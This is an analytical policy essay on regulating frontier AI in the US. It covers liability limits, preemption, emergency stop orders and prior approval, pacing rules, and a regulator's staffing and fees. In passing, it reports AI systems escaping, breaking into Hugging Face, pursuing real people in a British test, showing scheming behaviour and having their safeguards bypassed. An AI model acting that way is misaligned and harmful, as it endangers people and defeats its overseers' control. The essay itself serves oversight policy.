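Nuclear power faced the same difficulty, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators now buy $500 million of private insurance for each plant. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the other reactors must also contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining costs.

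If six AI developers each promised $10 billion, they would create a $60 billion fund. Each would have a financial reason to worry about the other five, and they understand one another's technology better than an insurer would. But $60 billion is less than a third of what the example requires, and critics of Price-Anderson fairly call its limit on liability a subsidy. A similar limit for AI would be a mistake unless strict safety rules came with it.

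In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed collecting some of the money before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes a small harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the danger it created. If an escaped model did $10 million in damage and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $500 billion, the developer would owe another $500 million, which it could pay, though it could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

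Weil's idea solves the right problem, but the courts limit it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the actual harm will rarely be constitutional. The developer in the example would therefore probably owe less than $100 million in punitive damages. Experts would also argue at length over the 1 in 1,000 figure. A statutory fine for serious near misses would avoid the limit on punitive damages, though it would need an exception for companies that promptly report an innocent near miss.

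Shavell argued in 1984 that safety regulation has the advantage over liability when the harm could exceed a company's assets or the company could escape a lawsuit, and that liability has the advantage when the company knows more about the danger than the regulator. Both cases apply to frontier AI. Lawsuits can handle a $50 million break-in quite well, and they can punish mistakes that regulators did not foresee. Preventing an epidemic has to depend mostly on rules that apply beforehand.

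### Who can bring a case

The Under Secretary who would administer the July FRONTIER Act could neither fine nor sue a developer, but the Attorney General could seek penalties and an injunction (a court order to comply). The injunction may matter more than the penalties, because a company that ignored it would be in contempt of court, and a judge can keep raising fines for contempt until the company obeys.

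State attorneys general who opt in could bring the same kinds of cases, but only the US Attorney General could enforce an emergency order. An IVO could refer violations to the attorneys general. The bill would give ordinary people no new right to sue developers, though their existing rights under state law would mostly remain.

Giving the states this role protects against an Attorney General who doesn't want to act. If the federal government would pursue half of all provable violations, and some state would independently pursue half, the chance that at least one of them pursues a given violation rises from 50% to 75%. In Becker's terms, that deters violations as much as raising every fine by half.

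This protection has a gap, however, because once the Attorney General sues, no state can file a case over the same violations, and any state case already under way must pause. A paused case can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding resolution on the merits. A friendly administration could therefore sue a favored company, settle for a token sum and perhaps end the states' cases. Requiring a judge to find a settlement adequate before it blocks a state would close most of the gap. The bill also doesn't specify what happens if two states seek the same penalty.

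The Supreme Court made it harder for a regulator to impose fines itself in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission had used an in-house judge to fine hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm $300,000 for fraud. The Court ruled 6–3 that they had a right to a jury, because the Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials for claims that resemble traditional lawsuits and securities fraud resembles ordinary fraud.

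The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let the workplace-safety agency impose fines without a jury because its technical safety rules had no traditional equivalent. Lower courts have had to work out where that exception ends, and in 2025 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached different results in two cases. In *Axalta Coating Systems v. FAA*, it upheld an in-house fine for shipping a leaking can of paint by air because the rules on hazardous cargo resembled those in *Atlas Roofing*. In *Sun Valley Orchards v. Department of Labor*, it held that a farm accused of breaking its promises to foreign workers was entitled to have the case heard in court rather than by the agency, because the claim resembled one for breach of contract.

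A fine for missing a required safety test would look more like the paint case, but a fine for a misleading public report would look more like fraud, so the developer would have a good argument that it was entitled to a jury trial. The FRONTIER Act avoids this question by sending all its civil penalties to court. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), a jury would decide whether the developer broke the law and the judge would set the amount of the penalty.

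That is safe but slow, and a case could easily outlast the model it concerns. Because *Jarkesy* is about money penalties, Congress could let the regulator issue correction orders itself and go to court only when a company ignored one. This would add the missing middle level of the pyramid with less constitutional risk than in-house fines. The company would still need a quick way to challenge an order it thought was wrong.

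### One national rule

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. If it preempts state AI rules, states can no longer impose fines for breaking them, so a weak federal law could deter developers less than current law does.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that this clause made it harmful overall. Courts tend to judge a state law by what it does rather than how the state describes it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk as a forbidden regulation of slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state rule about how chatbots treat children might be blocked if developers could comply only by changing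 how they train their models. Bullock worried even more that the clause would block laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as the risks became harder to deny.

The July text partly addresses this by limiting the ban to transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. It explicitly preserves generally applicable laws and rules that protect children. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) wrote in a summary of the bill that the clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies." This is close to the one-for-one exchange Bullock had said would be reasonable. A strict liability law like the Future of Life Institute's would probably survive too, because it requires compensation instead of disclosures or audits.

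But the clause no longer expires after three years. It bans state reporting rules for incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty to report incidents covers only models above 10^26 operations. If a developer lost control of a model below that threshold, no state could require a report. The text also forbids states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations. Its sponsors meant to displace California's law, but California could argue that obligations in force since January 2026 aren't new.

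The case for a single national rule is stronger than its opponents sometimes admit. The bill's sponsors, as Ripon Advance reports, want to avoid a patchwork of state standards. An epidemic wouldn't stop at a state border, and a developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Illinois. Bullock, who opposed the June clause, agrees that only the federal government has the expertise and resources for complex regulation. For example, xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare and general framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. A federal agency that set minimum standards could demand one. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presented the June draft as a way to make the best state laws national standards. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that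 the draft would largely have left states in charge of how people use AI.

Opponents reply that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling," a phrase quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Recent history supports them. Three states have passed frontier AI laws while Congress has passed none, so an inadequate federal law might stay that way for years. But the state record is modest. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed and that those close to existing company practice became law.

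The patchwork of laws is also only a modest burden today, because the three state laws are very similar. A company sending much the same incident report to four governments would spend some extra hours on it. The burden would become serious if states required conflicting tests or different safeguards. To prevent that, Congress could override only the state rules that make it impossible to comply with federal ones, and let one report satisfy every government. It could also have courts reduce a penalty when a company has already paid another government for the same violation.

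The SAFE AI sponsors and the ARI coalition want a federal floor, which would let states keep the power to set stricter requirements. It would also keep a second set of enforcers, who could act under their own statutes even after a federal settlement. That makes a floor the better choice while nobody knows how well a federal regulator would work. If the regulator proved competent and state laws began to conflict, Congress would have a good reason to override those laws.

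Neither approach is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Senate negotiators had been working on a draft that would override state AI laws, but their talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). For now, California is the only American government that can impose fines under a frontier AI law, and those fines are capped at $1 million per violation.

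## Approval before release and orders to stop

California can fine a developer $1 million for breaking its frontier AI law, but a fine cannot take back a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them, or undo an epidemic. The threat of a fine may make companies more careful, but it does not stop a company that honestly misjudges the danger, and it does little to deter one that would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. The government therefore needs a way to act before irreversible harm occurs.

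Prior approval, also called licensing, means that a developer may not train, use or release a model until the regulator consents. If the government relies on emergency orders instead, the developer may go ahead unless it is ordered to stop, and the government has to justify the order. The choice matters most when nobody knows yet whether a model is dangerous. If the necessary tests take six weeks, a developer that needs approval has to wait for them to finish, while one subject only to emergency orders can sell the model in the meantime.

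A deadline can make prior approval much weaker. Khan points out that under OpenAI's proposed federal framework, the government's testing center would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if the center ran out of time. If the law allowed 30 days and the evaluation took 60, the developer could release the model with half the evaluation unfinished.

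### What the government reviews today

The Commerce Department's testing center already examines some models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since 2024 and have updated them.

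President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), added another kind of review. It tells several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model." A developer can then ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The government's access comes before the partners' access, so the government may see a model well over a month before the public does.

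Everything the developer does under the order is voluntary. The order sets no maximum score, gives nobody the power to delay a release, and states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." It also determines which models are covered only by their hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help design a virus would not be covered.

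The rules of this voluntary review are secret. In August, Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders still could not tell which models it covered, or whether a participating developer could also share its model with foreign governments. The law firm Ropes & Gray took a similar view of the June order in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), which describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it sets up a substantial system for reviewing models before release.

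A company might well treat a voluntary review as compulsory after what happened to Anthropic the same month. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June.

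The government can already use export law to take a model off the market, at least for a few weeks. But that law was written to keep sensitive goods out of foreign hands, and it does little about the most worrying cases, such as an American company using a dangerous model in its own offices. It also largely exempts the government's decisions from ordinary court review.

### How a FRONTIER Act order would work

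The July FRONTIER Act would create a proper procedure. For example, an IVO might warn the Secretary of Commerce that a new model could help people make a biological weapon. If the Secretary made a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could issue a provisional order, even without a technical assessment. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

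The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order. If the Secretary decides that there is no time, the Secretary must put the reasons in writing, and the developer gets its chance promptly afterward. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. If that happened on March 1, the text from the U.S. House of Representatives would produce this timetable:

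| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 11 | Developer applies for an expedited hearing |
| April 10 | Secretary decides the case, within 30 days of the application |
| April 15 | Provisional order lapses after 45 days, unless a final order replaces it |
| July 14 | Final order lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show the developer all the information behind the order and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it. This would have helped Anthropic, which complained in June that it had seen almost none of the government's evidence. But the bill doesn't define "adequate," and the Secretary who issued the order also chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision.

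A final order requires more than a provisional one. The Secretary must make a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons, and must apply any assessment methods the department has published. The Secretary can renew the order as often as necessary, for up to 90 days each time, but every renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The developer can apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

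Either kind of order can be narrow. For example, it could stop the public from using the model while letting hospitals continue, or allow sales only while a certain filter is running. If this option had existed in June, the government could have told Anthropic to block the technique the Amazon researchers had found, instead of restricting users by nationality.

The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, but can't substitute its own opinion about the danger.

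The timetable has two faults, one bad for safety and the other for developers. The first is that a provisional order can lapse before the hearing decision, as it would if the decision came on April 17 instead of April 10. The Secretary could not then issue a final order, because the bill allows one only while a provisional order is in effect. Nor could the Secretary issue another provisional order without materially different facts. A late decision could therefore leave no order in force against a dangerous model. Congress could fix this by keeping the provisional order in force until a few days after the decision, with an outer limit of perhaps 60 days.

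The limits on court review are a bigger concern for developers. No court could review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on certain constitutional claims. If the Secretary let a provisional order run for 45 days and then dropped the matter, apparently no court could ever rule on whether the evidence had justified it. The June controls on Anthropic lasted less than 45 days, so a Secretary could impose the same kind of controls under the bill without having to defend them in court.

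The bill tries to stop officials from using other laws instead. The Office of Rep. Trahan explains that its procedure would be the only way for any federal official, explicitly including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any attempt to get around it. But the ban covers only restrictions imposed because of such a risk, so an administration that restricted a model to keep it from foreign spies could argue that the ban didn't apply.

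### Other ways to block a model

Several other proposals would let the government stop a model, but they differ over who decides and what happens in the meantime.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | While the decision is pending |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | Developer may proceed |
| MONITOR Act | Government, by withholding approval | Developer waits |
| SAFE AI draft | Commerce Department | Developer waits for tests, once the standards apply |
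| Lieu–Moran bill | Department of Homeland Security | Developer may proceed |
| Anthropic's October draft | Federal court, at Commerce's request | Developer may proceed |

The MONITOR Act is the clearest case of prior approval, but it applies at release, so it may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use. The SAFE AI draft would also cover internal use. Its sponsors sensibly exempted emergency halts from its 18-month delay, because halts don't depend on standards that nobody has written yet.

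Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on July 23, days after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Roll Call reports that it would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control. A company without the switch could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum. The department's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. Requiring the switch in advance is a good idea, because an order to stop is useless if the company can't obey it quickly. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement.

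The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes close to licensing because it makes testing compulsory, but it doesn't make release depend on a passing result. According to AGORA, developers in the Energy Department's testing program would have to hand over whatever it requested, including training data and model weights. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says that some of the tests would be classified and would look for loss of control and "scheming behavior," among other dangers. In September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing for a vote.

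Anthropic's leaked draft would give the government the least power to block a model. Hashim explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law.

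Hashim reads the draft as an attempt at self-protection by a company that a capricious administration has targeted. The company's fear is reasonable after June, and a judge is a better safeguard against a vindictive official than a hearing inside the official's own department. But the draft protects the company so heavily that it would also obstruct an honest regulator with good evidence. Hashim does prefer its provisions on company security to the FRONTIER Act's, and credits it with addressing containment failures and AI research done by AI. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics that the clause on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Cimino also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

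Stan relayed that the Senate negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have to block models, and their talks stalled before they settled the question. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts on testing.

### A wrong stop and a wrong release

A regulator with the power to stop models will sometimes stop a safe one or allow a dangerous one. A simple rule compares the two errors. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the regulator should stop it when:

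p × harm the stop would prevent > (1 − p) × cost of stopping a safe model

Suppose that stopping a safe model for 45 days costs its developer and users $1 billion, and that allowing a dangerous one for 45 days causes $200 billion in damage that a stop would have prevented. The expected losses are equal when the chance that the model is dangerous is 1 in 201, so the regulator should stop the model if the chance is higher than that. If the stop would prevent only half the damage, perhaps because criminals could use a competitor's model instead, the cutoff rises to 1 in 101.

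These cutoffs are far below what people usually mean by proof. If the law made the government show that a disaster would probably happen, a model with a 10% chance of causing $200 billion in damage would stay on the market, at an expected cost of $20 billion. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because the Secretary has to show a material risk of harm, not that the harm will occur. By contrast, Anthropic's draft would require the court to count the cost of wrongly stopping a model but does not mention the cost of wrongly releasing one, which is much larger in this example.

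The FRONTIER Act allows partial restrictions, which makes it easier to act on weak evidence. Suppose limiting the model to vetted customers would cost $100 million if the model is safe and prevent $160 billion of the $200 billion in damage if it isn't. The restriction is worth imposing if the chance of danger exceeds about 1 in 1,600. A complete stop would cost another $900 million and prevent another $40 billion in damage, so it is worth the extra cost only if the chance exceeds about 1 in 45. Between those two probabilities, a regulator that could only ban the model or leave it alone would do worse than one that could also restrict it.

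The same arithmetic can compare prior approval with emergency orders. Suppose developers release 200 frontier models over ten years, and one of them would cause $200 billion in damage. Prior approval delays every release at a cost of $500 million each, or $100 billion in total. It has an 80% chance of catching the dangerous model, which saves an expected $160 billion. Emergency orders wrongly stop ten safe models at a cost of $1 billion each. They have only a 40% chance of catching the dangerous model in time, because the regulator often learns of the problem too late, so they save an expected $80 billion. Compared with doing nothing, the expected net benefit is $60 billion for prior approval and $70 billion for emergency orders, so the two are nearly tied.

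If two of the 200 models were dangerous, prior approval would have a net benefit of $220 billion, compared with $150 billion for emergency orders. The case for prior approval therefore gets stronger as models become more dangerous, and also if the review can run during the developer's own tests, because the delay then costs less. All these inputs are invented, and real estimates of harm are uncertain enough to change the answer, but a legislator who prefers one system has to make assumptions about each input.

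### What "imminent" leaves out

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act requires an "imminent catastrophic risk," which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." This definition leaves unclear whether the harm itself must be close. A catastrophic risk is only a possibility of harm, so any serious risk that exists today is arguably "present," even if the harm could be years away. But that reading gives "imminent" no effect, and judges usually avoid interpretations that make a word pointless, so a court might well require the harm to be close.

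Under the narrower reading, the Secretary could stop a model that criminals were already using to plan an attack, but probably not a danger that built slowly. For example, a company might let AI agents write a little more of its code each month and let other agents review it, until no person understood the system that was supposed to contain them. No catastrophe would clearly be about to happen at any point.

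Weighing costs and benefits 45 days at a time can also keep a regulator from ever acting on a slow risk. Suppose a company's practices carry a 2% annual chance of a $200 billion disaster. Over any 45 days, the chance is about 0.25% and the expected damage is about $500 million. If stopping the model for those 45 days would cost $1 billion, the stop would not be worthwhile. The regulator would reach the same answer every 45 days and never act, even though the chance of disaster over five years is almost 10% and a permanent repair costing $2 billion would be well worth the money.

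The FRONTIER Act lacks an ordinary correction order, which would suit slow-building risks better than a longer emergency order. A longer pause would not help much, because the company needs to change its practices. The government could issue a correction order on adequate evidence of a material risk, whether or not the risk was imminent, and could give the company months to comply and to appeal. Without such an order, the government cannot intervene directly against slow-building risks, because the bill allows direct intervention only when a risk is "imminent."

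### Published weights, internal models and unclear tests

Published weights are the hardest case for an emergency order, because people unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded them could keep using them. The order would stop the developer from distributing the model or releasing updates, and might also bind a website hosting the weights on the developer's behalf.

The order therefore has to come before publication, but the regulator may not know that publication is coming. Under the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules, an official might first read about a dangerous model on the day its weights went online. Requiring 30 days' notice before publication would give the Secretary time to act. For models that cross a dangerous capability threshold even after someone has retrained them, requiring approval would be better still, because publication can't be undone.

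A model that only the company's own staff use is much easier to stop but harder to find out about. ARI asked the Senate in a letter for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally." The FRONTIER Act allows orders against internal use, and the company fully controls the computers. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is good evidence that a large developer could comply with a kill-switch rule, and that a legal deadline of a few minutes would not be unreasonable.

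OpenAI's system makes a quick response possible, but someone has to order the halt, and most of the delay would probably come from detecting the problem and deciding what to do. In the British test in July, Claude Mythos 5 pursued real people for up to three days before anyone noticed. A halt also can't recall a copy of the model that has reached another computer, or remove a program that the model has installed there.

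Unclear test results are the most common difficulty, and when they occur, the legal default usually decides the outcome. Suppose a model completes a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The developer's experts think its safeguards would stop criminals, but the IVO's experts disagree. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to resolve the doubt before release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model could stay on sale until the Secretary had adequate evidence of an imminent risk, while under Anthropic's draft, it would stay on sale until a judge was convinced.

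The partial restriction suits this case. If the regulator thought there was a 1% chance of danger, the earlier figures would justify limiting the model to vetted customers but not stopping it completely. The order could last until the developer and the IVO had repeated the disputed test. The bill requires every order to state the criteria for lifting it, so this one could specify which test result would end the restriction.

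### Rules on pace

Approvals and stop orders apply to one model at a time. A pacing rule limits how quickly models improve, so that testing and safeguards can keep up.

Under the SAFE AI draft's limits on capability growth, CAISSI might, for example, limit a new model's score on some broad index to ten points above that of the company's last approved model. A developer learns the score only after training, so the rule would in practice restrict the use of a model that already exists. The developer would also want a low score and could get one by giving the model poor tools or too little time, so CAISSI would have to run the tests itself or repeat them.

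Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said when he signed the White House accord in September that the way to address AI's risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In November, he outlined legislation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. This would give the government a much stronger role than the draft his company had circulated a month earlier.

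Amodei also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Release rules do not stop a company from using a new model for research on the day it finishes training. Hidden flaws in that model might then affect its successor before anyone outside the company had examined either model.

A 90-day wait would set a company back by less than 90 days, because its staff could keep working with their older models. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company would lose 45 days of progress. If it would make research ten times as fast, the company would lose 81 days. The rule slows development most when AI is speeding it up most, which is also when evaluators most need the time. But the law would have to define "much stronger," and the regulator should compare each model with the last one that completed a full review, so that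 a series of small improvements could still count as a large one.

Amodei opposes a general pause. Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further than either proposal. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes his bill, which would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. A permanent ban requires somebody to decide which systems count as superintelligent, preferably before a company builds one, but it doesn't require a judgment about how fast AI should develop.

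### Competition with China

The most common objection to all these powers is that Chinese developers would catch up while American ones waited. Suppose the nearest Chinese lab is three months behind. In the example above, a 90-day wait sets American developers back 45 days, which is half of that lead. Two such waits in a year would eliminate the lead if Chinese labs didn't slow down.

That is a serious argument against long delays for every model, but a weaker one against emergency orders. An order that stopped one company's model for 45 days would leave its American competitors free to continue. The order could also exempt government users, so the armed forces would not have to wait. Chinese labs make some of their progress by training on the outputs of American models, so delaying a public release may slow those labs too. A lead is also of little use if the leading model escapes or a foreign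 government steals it.

The objection is also weaker when the American lead in a dangerous ability is large. In the July tests, Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. A regulator could reasonably allow longer reviews for abilities in which no foreign competitor is close, and shorten them as the gap narrows. Pacing rules remain the hardest to defend against this objection because they slow every leading American company at once. They would work much better with an agreement that bound Chinese developers too.

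### Open-weight developers

Developers who publish their models' weights object that prior approval would hurt them most. They can't promise to monitor customers or turn on a filter later, so a regulator might refuse to approve a model that a company could sell if it kept the weights private. Such refusals would harm the universities and small companies that depend on open models, and would concentrate the technology in a few large firms. They would not stop Americans from downloading weights published abroad.

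The different treatment is fair to the extent that it gives companies more freedom to release a model early when they can withdraw it later. But the regulator should ask how much publishing the weights would add to the danger. If equally capable weights are already available, refusing permission deprives users of the model and protects hardly anybody. As with capability tests, the regulator should compare the model with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest available model. Most open models are well behind the frontier and should need no approval.

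### Prior restraint and due process

Under the First Amendment, courts are especially reluctant to allow prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would endanger national security.

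Whether model weights are speech is unsettled. The closest precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software without an export license. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held, by two votes to one, that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on the software's source code. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. Programmers read source code to learn from each other, but nobody can read a trillion weights, so the government could argue that weights are closer to a machine than to a book. Its case would be strongest for an order against internal use or sales, where the company publishes nothing, and weakest for a ban on publishing weights.

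If a court did treat weights as speech, the FRONTIER Act's timetable would be hard to defend. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the censor and allowed a restraint before a court hearing only for a short, fixed period, followed by a prompt decision from a judge. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the Secretary, but 45 days without a judge is long by that standard. The MONITOR Act's licensing system would need similar protections.

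Companies also have a right to due process, which usually means a hearing before the government takes away something valuable, except in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a dangerous mine at once, because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterward. The government had to answer an owner's request for temporary relief within five days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could wait 30 days for the Secretary's decision on its application.

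Congress could meet most of these objections by letting the Secretary stop a model the same day but requiring the Secretary to defend the order before a judge within a week. The judge would see the classified evidence, weigh the harm of wrongly releasing the model as well as wrongly stopping it, and decide whether the order should continue until the full hearing. Federal courts already work at this speed. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and one issued without notice to the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the court extends it.

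## The staff, money and independence a regulator needs

A regulator's capacity is its ability to do the work the law assigns it, on time. If the Secretary of Commerce had to defend an emergency order before a judge within a week, someone in the department would already need to know the AI model involved well, because officials who began testing it on the day of the order would have little to show the judge. Capacity requires people who understand frontier models, computers to test them on, lawyers, secure access to companies' secrets and classified information, and the money to pay for it all. It also requires independence, because a well-staffed regulator is of little use if it softens its findings to please a company or a president.

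A regulator's capacity can matter more than its legal powers. Khan argues that the deadline in OpenAI's proposed framework would make the government's review binding only to the extent that its testing center could finish evaluations on time. If the center could fully evaluate 12 models a year and developers submitted 24, half of the models could reach the public without a finished evaluation.

### A year's work under the FRONTIER Act

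The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets enough fixed duties for a rough estimate of the workload. Suppose eight companies are in the top tier. Each year, their IVOs would submit at least 16 reports, at least one every six months for each company. The companies would also send 32 quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use and 8 yearly audits. The other quantities in the table and the time each task takes are assumptions. A staff-week is one person's work for a week.

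| Work | Number a year | Staff-weeks each | Total staff-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVO reports and companies' replies | 16 | 12 | 192 |
| Summaries of internal risk | 32 | 3 | 96 |
| Compliance audits | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Incident notices | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| Licensing and supervising IVOs | 6 | 20 | 120 |
| Disputes over redactions | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Emergency orders and hearings | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| Rules and reports to Congress | 4 | 35 | 140 |
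| **Total** | | | **880** |

If each employee works 44 weeks a year after leave and training, the regulator would need 20 people for this work. It would need 53 if it received 400 incident notices a year instead of 40.

An average also doesn't show how much work there is in the busiest weeks. A provisional emergency order lasts 45 days, so 60 staff-weeks of work on one order would occupy about nine people full time until it lapsed. Two orders at once would occupy almost the whole staff of 20, leaving few people to handle incident notices from other companies. A regulator therefore needs some spare capacity, even though it can look wasteful in a quiet year.

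The bill requires the Under Secretary to review every incident notice and every summary of internal risk, but it has no such requirement for IVO reports, which are the most informative documents. An overworked regulator could file those reports unread without breaking the law.

All this work consists of reading, meeting and writing. A regulator that wanted to check the IVOs' results would need its own testers. If it examined 24 important models a year and each examination took 40 staff-weeks, it would need another 22 people. Stationing four government evaluators at each of the eight companies, roughly as the SAFE AI draft proposes, would require 32 more people, bringing the total to 74.

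The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charged companies $318 per hour of staff time in fiscal year 2025, a rate that also covers managers, support staff and offices. At that rate, the 74 people would cost about $41 million a year, including about $11 million for the paperwork. Renting 1,000 H100 chips all year at $2 an hour each would add $17.5 million, for a total of about $59 million.

### What existing regulators have

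CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing center, gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That is slightly less than the estimated cost of the FRONTIER Act's paperwork, which doesn't include testing models. At the NRC's rate, the $10 million would pay for about 18 people.

The UK AI Security Institute has roughly $80 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has no power to regulate companies, so it can spend almost all of its budget on research and testing. The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers over general-purpose models. It had more than 125 employees in 2025, but many of them worked on other things, such as helping European companies adopt AI.

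The NRC had a budget of about $940 million and roughly 2,800 staff in 2025. That is about $10 million for each of the country's 94 commercial reactors, as much as CAISI gets to examine the whole AI industry. The figure slightly overstates spending per reactor, because the NRC also oversees nuclear fuel, waste and medical materials. Even a tenth of the NRC's budget would be more than enough for the 74-person regulator described above.

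### Fees and deadlines

Companies could pay for their own supervision. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from some excluded activities. If eight developers split $59 million a year equally, each would pay about $7.4 million. A top-tier developer has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so the fee would add at most about 0.2% to that spending.

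The July FRONTIER Act would charge large developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. Processing eight forms a year costs very little, so the rest of the regulator's budget would have to come from Congress. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no section that authorizes money for the regulator.

The bill's June draft was much more generous. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, it authorized $100 million a year for the testing center from 2027 to 2029 and let the center collect fees from IVOs and large developers. Congress often appropriates less than it authorizes, but the sponsors evidently thought in June that the work required about ten times CAISSI's current budget. The July bill assigns even more work.

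In 1992, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies for reviews in return for meeting deadlines. The agency hired more reviewers, and the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026. The FDA now aims to review most new drugs within ten months of accepting the application, or six for the most urgent. If the agency misses that goal, the company still has to wait for approval.

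Deadlines can still lead to worse decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although economists at the agency disputed their data. The industry also gains some influence because the FDA negotiates its goals with drug companies before Congress renews the fees every five years. An AI regulator could avoid that influence if the statute set the fee by a formula based on development spending. A company should owe the same amount whether the regulator approves its model, restricts it or takes an extra month to decide.

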